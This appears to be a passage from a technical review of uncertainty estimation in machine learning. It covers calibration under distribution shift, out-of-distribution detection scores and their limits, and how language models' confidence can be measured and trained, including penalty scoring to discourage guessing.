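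Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and DDU among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although they need little computation. Their main weakness is feature collapse, in which a network can discard the differences that make an input unfamiliar. For example, if a network has learned to separate cows from camels using only the background, a zebra on grass could have almost the same features as a cow on grass, and its distance from the training data would be close to zero. SNGP is designed to prevent this by constraining the network so that very different inputs keep different features. This constraint builds in an assumption about which inputs are similar, as a prior does in Bayesian averaging.

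### Early tests of calibration under shift

In 2019, researchers tested whether these methods stay calibrated when conditions change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each at five strengths. The table shows the expected calibration error for the median distorted test set and for one at the 75th percentile, meaning that three quarters of the distorted sets had a lower error:

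| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method became less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger, but ensembles worsened the least. They had ten members, though five gave most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain their advantage, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and strong distortions.

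The results were less encouraging outside image recognition. To imitate changing conditions in online advertising, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the categories describing each advertisement. Neither temperature scaling nor the ensemble reduced the median calibration error, which was 9.7% for an ordinary network, 11.3% with temperature scaling and 10.0% for the ensemble. In another test, networks had to classify DNA from ten groups of bacteria, mixed with DNA from 60 groups that were missing from the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

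The ranking of methods also depended on the task. Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. A method that does well on a small test may therefore be impractical on a large one.

### Fine-tuned language models

Calibration often gets worse when developers fine-tune a language model on a small dataset. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, compared ways of preventing this. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA. They tested it on other school science questions, a small shift from the training data, and on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health, a larger shift.

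The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the two test sets with a small shift and the four with a larger one:

| Method | Familiar questions | Small shift | Larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.8% | 19.0% | 35.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.8% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Averaging saved versions from one training run | 4.7% | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 7.9% | 18.2% |
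| Laplace approximation | 3.5% | 4.3% | 17.2% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 78% on familiar questions to an average of 42% under the larger shift. If the calibration errors are all overconfidence, which is likely, the model's average confidence fell much less, from about 88% to 78%.

Monte Carlo dropout, which had done well on distorted images, made almost no difference here. Temperature scaling halved the calibration error under the larger shift, so it does not always deserve the poor reputation it gained in 2019. A Laplace approximation covering only the last layer had a calibration error of 34.3% under the larger shift, almost as bad as the ordinary model's.

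Lin and colleagues' method, Bayesian-LoRA, learns a probability distribution over the additional weights and averages the predictions of a few samples from it. It was the best calibrated method on computer science, law and health, but the Laplace approximation was better calibrated on engineering and on all the science questions. Bayesian-LoRA took about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA, and 2.8 times as long to answer when using four samples. The calibration comparison did not include a deep ensemble. In a separate comparison, an ensemble of three fine-tuned versions took about three times the memory, training time and answering time of one.

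Another approach is to prevent overconfidence during training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models were best calibrated early in training or fine-tuning. Later training added little accuracy but made calibration much worse. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalises the later one for moving too far from the copy's predictions and grouping of the examples.

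Researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on that set and three others. With ordinary fine-tuning, the calibration error was 6.5% on ARC-Easy and about the same on SciQ, another set of science questions, where accuracy was also similar. The error was 18.3% on the harder ARC-Challenge questions and 25.4% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Their method reduced the four errors to 1.7%, 2.5%, 9.3% and 12.5%, although accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by about 2 percentage points.

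Unfamiliarity may explain little of the ordinary model's poor result on ARC-Challenge. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ARC-Challenge itself, its calibration error was 17.2%, only a point lower. Their method improved calibration on familiar questions, which made the effect of unfamiliar ones easier to see. Its error was 3.6% after training on ARC-Challenge and almost 6 points higher after training on a different set of questions.

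For full-sized language models, training several independent copies is usually too expensive. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use small draft models instead. Some systems already use a draft model to generate text faster, by having it propose the next few words for the large model to check. The researchers estimate uncertainty about each word by adding two quantities: how much several drafts disagree, and how far their average prediction is from the large model's. The second quantity can reveal a mistake that all the drafts share, but only if the large model doesn't share it too.

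Draft models trained to copy the large model too closely stop disagreeing, so Park and colleagues trained each one on a different part of the data. On primary-school maths problems, this reduced the error of the uncertainty estimate by up to 37% compared with other methods. They measured that error against the disagreement among copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to which they had added random noise. Those copies could all lack the same knowledge, so matching their disagreement does not guarantee that the estimate will rise when a question involves something the model never learned. In a more direct test, the drafts detected false answers about as well as a method that runs the large model repeatedly, with much less computation.

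## How well can unfamiliar inputs be detected?

Uncertainty estimates would be especially useful if they could separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each input x a score S(x) for how unlike the training data it seems, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold λ:

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ

Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning developers add them to a finished model without retraining it. In most tests, the unfamiliar inputs show something outside the model's categories, such as an apple given to a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles.

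### The main scores

The simplest detector flags inputs for which the model's highest class probability, maxₖ pₖ, is low. It fails when the model assigns a high probability to one class for an unfamiliar input, as ReLU networks do for inputs far from their training data.

A popular alternative is the energy score:

E(x) = −log Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Here zₖ is the model's score for category k before the softmax, and high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Unlike the softmax probabilities, energy depends on how large the scores are. Suppose a model gives a familiar photograph scores of 10 and 2, and a strange one scores of 4 and −4. The gap is 8 in both cases, so the highest probability is 99.97% for each. But the energy is about −10 for the familiar photograph and −4 for the strange one.

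Other detectors measure distance in the network's feature space. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

f(x) is the input's features, μ_c is the average of the features for category c, and Σ describes how the features vary within categories. With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest category's average. A related method, KNN, measures the distance to nearby training examples instead of to averages.

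A detector can also use a generative model, which learns a probability density p(x) for whole images, and flag images with low density. However, in 2018 several groups found that such models could assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to their own training images. In the standard example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers.

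One explanation is that the most likely inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but its probability is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Typical sequences have about 900 heads. A detector that flags only unlikely sequences would accept the all-heads sequence. Other researchers have pointed to the building blocks of particular generative models, or to the simplicity of some unfamiliar images, which makes their pixels easy to predict.

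*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In the paper's example, familiar values follow a normal curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −3 and 3 the same likelihood, although −3 is almost certainly familiar. It rates a random unfamiliar value as less likely than a random familiar one 86% of the time. A very bad model, centred far below 0, in effect flags the largest values and gets 92% of these comparisons right.

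A statistical model of real image features, taken from ImageNet, also became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as the researchers deliberately made it less accurate.

### AUROC and false alarms

Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC of the sepsis models. Here it is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold, so researchers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. This is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Some papers swap the two groups, so their FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

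A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs has a false-alarm rate of 43% at an AUROC of 90%, and about 20% at an AUROC of 96%.

Even the second detector would mostly raise false alarms if unfamiliar inputs were rare. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 inputs:

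| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,980 | 2,075 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 7,920 | 7,925 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,075 alarms, or 4.6%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to just under 1%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 0.06% of the unflagged inputs are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, about 35% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC does not depend on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and developers seldom know that share in advance.

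### Near and far novelty

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on near novelty, such as photographs of other objects, and far novelty, such as textures. The table gives AUROC for five post-hoc detectors. ASH prunes and rescales a network's internal activations before computing a score.

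| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On near novelty for ImageNet, it was only about two points better than the simplest score, the highest class probability. The gap between near and far novelty on ImageNet is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers sorted those test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. They sorted the CIFAR-10 sets by content, and the gap there was smaller.

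Training a model to be unsure about unrelated images helped it detect unfamiliar inputs on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC for near novelty from 80.3% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not try it on the full ImageNet because they could hardly find training images that did not overlap with the test images.

Newer tests show that unfamiliar inputs are still difficult to detect when they resemble familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set, using some that show nothing from any ImageNet category. The lowest FPR@95 for any pairing of a model with one of 21 detectors was 64.4%. One strong model, EVA02-L, had an average FPR@95 of 21.2% on other test sets and 65.0% on this one.

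Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cleaned 11 older test sets, and the average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traced an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing, to a test on scanned documents that treated memos as unfamiliar. The model had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. Removing the memos and retraining the model raised the AUROC to 91.1%. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign that this mistake is common.

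Outside image recognition, detection can fail almost completely. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had seen no unfamiliar examples had a median AUROC within one percentage point of guessing (50%). Classifiers trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar materials averaged only about 54%, so the models' features seem to contain little information about which materials were unfamiliar.

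### Training recipes

More accurate models were better at detecting unfamiliar images only up to a point in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). The study ran 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The standard version is right 76.2% of the time. Among versions less accurate than that, higher accuracy went with better detection (correlation 0.38), but among more accurate versions the relationship was slightly negative (−0.08).

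The kind of novelty explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training recipe and detector explained another 21%, much more than either did alone. The detector SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely and were close to their best with the standard recipe. The researchers suspect that developers had tuned detectors like SCALE to standard models. Some modern recipes, such as training on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the model's highest scores, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

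GRAM, a 2020 detector that compares statistics from many layers of the network, was less sensitive to the recipe, with an AUROC that averaged less than two points below its result with the standard version. The main study covered only one network design, but *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also notes that many detectors give very uneven results on medical and industrial images, outside the settings where researchers developed them.

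### The impossibility result

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar data. In their setting, an algorithm is trained only on independent labelled examples of familiar data. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its set of candidate detectors can achieve as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the theory allows.

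If the theory allows every combination, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the candidate detectors flag the same inputs. One cause is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 10% of familiar images and all unfamiliar images are grey smudges. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, about ten in eleven smudges are familiar, so the detector should accept them. If half are unfamiliar, about ten in eleven smudges are unfamiliar, so the detector should flag them. The training data is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn which rule is better from it.

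Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for sets of candidate detectors that have a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs. Most neural networks of a fixed size meet the first condition. The familiar examples always leave gaps, and the algorithm cannot determine whether new inputs in those gaps will be familiar. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the exception has little practical value.

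The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem. Both papers also identify cases where detection is learnable. Suppose inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single candidate detector is close to the best possible both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that could occur with it. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different detectors for different situations.

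Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by proving that a lack of overlap is not enough even if the algorithm may choose any detector and the number of examples it needs may depend on the data. But if a gap of known size τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the algorithm can simply accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never misses an unfamiliar input, because none can be that close to a familiar one. False alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region.

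With ten features and a region ten times as wide as the gap, filling that region could take on the order of ten billion examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without a gap if the two groups do not overlap and the density of at least one of them varies smoothly enough.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues instead object that the common scores don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are, and confidence scores measure how sure the model is about which known category to choose.

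Distance scores can fail when a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

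A model can be unsure about a familiar image and confident about an unfamiliar one. For example, it may be unsure which label to choose for a familiar ImageNet photograph that shows several objects. When the researchers used confidence scores to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60%. Models were also as confident about unfamiliar images of stripes as about familiar images, so detection was no better than guessing.

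Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors aren't trained on unfamiliar images. On a difficult set of photographs, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect, even with features from DINOv2, a very large model trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might have found information that the linear one missed. Ordinary detectors did worse than the linear classifier. Using only the most informative features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection of other sets worse.

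Adding familiar training data can make detection worse, because it reduces the disagreement among models that Bayesian averaging and ensembles rely on. In an experiment with three categories, a Bayesian method became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew, until it was hardly better than a single model.

Adding an "anything else" category to the classifier addresses the criticism more directly, but it requires good examples of everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

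### Novelty and error

Even a perfect novelty detector would not detect errors perfectly. If an image shows an object outside the model's categories, any answer the model can give is wrong, but the model may still recognise a familiar object, such as a dog, in a blurry photograph. When Zhang and colleagues counted blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of known categories as familiar, detection became much harder for every method they tested.

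Suppose the tumour program that Koh and colleagues tested processes 1,000 slides from familiar hospitals and 1,000 from the new one. At the accuracies they measured, a perfect novelty detector would flag all 1,000 new slides, including 703 that the program classified correctly. It would also miss the program's 68 errors on the familiar slides.

Krumpl and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. The table gives AUROC for telling apart different pairs of groups:

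| Detector | Wrong and right answers on familiar images | Unfamiliar images and familiar ones classified correctly | Unfamiliar images and familiar ones classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM detected novel images equally well whether or not the model had classified the familiar images correctly, but it was useless for finding the familiar images that the model had misclassified. The highest class probability was good at finding those errors, but it often flagged them as novel. A developer who only wants to know which answers to distrust may still prefer the highest class probability, even though it detects novelty less well.

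Some apparent failures of detection may therefore be harmless. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI contains the same kind of question, so the model may have answered many of them correctly. The researchers also found that training for detection reduced accuracy in one case. When they trained an image classifier to be unsure about outside images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar categories fell by more than 10%.

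### The case for detectors

Defenders of detection can accept the impossibility result, because a detector can be useful without working everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data has helpful structure, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues' theory also supports using the highest class probability and energy as detection scores in some settings. It shows that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

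Medical images are often standardized, which can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Clinics photograph the retina with dedicated cameras under standard conditions, so telling these photographs from other images may be fairly simple, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). On harder tasks, developers can improve detection by training the model for it. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases. Fine-tuning a model with an energy-based loss gave the best detection and preserved its accuracy on familiar diseases.

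Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many categories generally improves detection. Their objection is strongest where developers cannot predict what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. A clinic can collect examples of images that staff might upload by mistake, but a self-driving car can encounter a different kind of unfamiliar input each time.

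## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

People often can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, because its training text covers so much of the web that nobody can say exactly what lies outside it. A question about a small village might be new to the model, or one of the billions of pages in its training text might have answered it. Researchers therefore usually study whether a model's confidence predicts which of its answers are wrong, rather than whether a question is new to it.

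Open-ended text also needs a different measure of confidence. An image classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of categories, but a language model can word one answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it could reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If each reply has a probability of 30%, no single wording is likely, but the total probability that the model answers Paris is at least 90%.

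### Signals of confidence

The cheapest signal comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens as it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, the product is 35% for ten tokens and 0.003% for a hundred. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 90% in both cases. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer.

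Developers can instead ask a model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure". This works even when a company gives no access to token probabilities. In a variant called P(True), developers show the model several of its own answers and ask whether the main one is true. They use the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

Sampling agreement measures how often a model's answers match when a program asks it the same question several times with random sampling switched on. This takes more computation than answering once. Developers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer will be right, but this requires labelled data.

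### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. The researchers sampled several answers to the same question and checked whether they meant the same thing.

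Their method samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. A second language model judges whether answer A implies answer B, given the question, and whether B implies A. Two answers share a group only if both are true. The semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates it from token probabilities. A simpler version, which worked about as well, uses the share of sampled answers that fall in the group.

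Suppose a model answers "When did the bridge open?" ten times, in different words each time:

| Meaning | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) log₂ P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| 1930 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| All | 10 | 1 | 1.295 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers had meant 1932, the entropy would have been zero. A measure that counted every wording as a separate answer would give log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, in both cases, so it could not distinguish the uncertain model from the certain one.

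Farquhar and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, science, general knowledge and simple maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0%, meaning a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 79.0% of the time. Entropy over wordings reached 69.1%, P(True) 69.8% and a probe 68.7%. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from labelled answers.

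Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. The measure can also be high when nothing is wrong. "Name a city in France" has many right answers, and the method does not distinguish this variety from a lack of knowledge. The program that groups answers by meaning can also make mistakes. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting dates for the launch of a television service, although the difference probably didn't matter.

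A newer comparison covers reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open ones with up to 14 billion parameters on maths and general questions:

| Signal | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 19.7% | 65.5% |
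| Token probabilities, final answer only | 29.6% | 62.2% |
| Stated confidence | 26.8% | 63.5% |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 9.0% | 83.6% |

Agreement was far better than the other signals at separating right answers from wrong ones, but measuring it with a hundred extra answers per question would be too expensive for most uses. Stated confidence did poorly even though the researchers had picked the best of ten prompts for it.

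### What later training does to calibration

Early evidence suggested that language models start out well calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses. Kalai and colleagues recount that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the final model was less so. However, the later training reduced hallucinations.

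The training objective helps explain the difference. If a base model consistently assigned probabilities that were too high to its most likely statements, scaling them down would lower its loss, so training on text tends to correct this bias. Rewarding right answers does not have the same effect. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, so a model gets the most reward on average by giving A a probability of 100%.

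Recent work finds a similar effect on stated confidence. For *CALIBER* (2026), Finlay, Kurien and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems. When they rewarded only right answers in the required format, the larger model's accuracy on new maths problems rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, but its calibration error also rose, from 13.7% to 16.2%, and its AUROC fell from 60.9% to 52.8%, close to guessing. On trivia questions, its calibration error rose from 29.8% to 41.8%. Later training need not have this effect, though. Calibration improved among the recent agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

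### Why guessing pays

Even a model with well-calibrated confidence may guess when it is unsure. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Better knowledge or web search would not remove this incentive, since some questions will remain unanswerable.

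Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, but a score that counts only correct answers can favor a model that makes far more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

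The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering pays on average when:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, leaving p > t, so answering gains points on average only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is one point when t is 50%, three when t is 75%, and nine when t is 90%. If the penalty is three points, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

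Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some national exams. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in each question, and changing the main tests instead of adding separate ones for hallucination. A model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be unless the test states its penalty. When the penalty is stated, one model can in principle do best at every penalty level by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold that the penalty sets.

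### A test of the remedy

The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. It compared ordinary answering with a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. The table gives accuracy, then the average score per question with a one-point penalty for errors. The researchers expressed this penalty as an equivalent rule that gives half credit for abstaining.

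| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated | Score, penalty stated and check used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalty stated, the check raised every score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, especially for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

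The models were still overconfident. When Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, the models abstained more often, but without the check all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. A penalty can make caution worthwhile, but a model also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right.

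The experiment shows that the new scoring would favour a method that reduces hallucinations. Nobody trained a model with the scoring, so the experiment doesn't show whether developers who adopted it would produce more truthful models. The researchers also acknowledge some objections. Users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test that does so is less realistic. Some errors are worse than others. For example, a wrong capacity limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

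Models differ greatly in how often they abstain when a prompt allows it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented microbe species and explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for unknown ones. About a third of all responses treated the species as real. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a low rate doesn't require a large model. However, a model that abstained on everything would also score well on this test.

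### Training confidence on maths and testing it elsewhere

Developers can also reward calibration directly. In the main version of CALIBER, a model states its confidence before and after its reasoning. The first number is compared with the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the second with whether this particular answer is right (1) or wrong (0). The reward falls with the square of each gap.

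When a model is scored on the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it gets the lowest error on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

Finlay and colleagues trained on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers, then tested the models on other subjects without further training. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and TriviaQA contains trivia. The table gives the calibration error of the confidence stated after reasoning:

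| Test | 7B, correctness reward only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, correctness reward only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 21.1% | 2.8% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 60.9% | 9.3% | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 31.7% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 11.1% |
| SimpleQA | 78.9% | 29.6% | 94.2% | 39.9% |

The improvement clearly carried over to other subjects. Much of it came simply from rewarding calibration. A simpler method, which asked the 30B model for its confidence only after it had answered, had a calibration error of 13.0% on GPQA, far below 40.0%. The maths results may look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same maths problems, but not the other tests, to choose which saved version of each model to report.

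SimpleQA was the hardest case, with the 30B models answering only about 5% of its questions correctly. If the calibration errors are all overconfidence, the model trained with the correctness reward was about 99% confident on average, and CALIBER reduced this to about 45%. Training on maths therefore made the model much more cautious about obscure facts, but its confidence was still about nine times its accuracy.

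A model can have low calibration error and still be poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On GPQA, the 7B model's confidence was roughly right on average, but its AUROC was only 58.5%, so its confidence was little help in deciding which answers to trust. Some of this is unavoidable on a multiple-choice test, because no confidence score can predict lucky guesses. The 30B model did better, with an AUROC of 73.1% on GPQA and 85.7% on TriviaQA. Its AUROC on maths was lower than on TriviaQA, at 79.7%, although its calibration was better on maths. A model's confidence scores can therefore rank answers well on a new subject even when the scores are too high.

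### Learning from agreement

CALIBER needs problems with known answers. Zollo and colleagues avoid this by using agreement between answers instead of correctness. For each training question, their program samples two answers from the model and records only whether they match. One match is weak evidence, but the average over many questions shows how often answers with similar features are repeated. A simple classifier learns to predict agreement from the model's internal activity, and a second step uses held-out questions to adjust the classifier's scores to match the observed rates of agreement. After training, the model has to answer each question only once.

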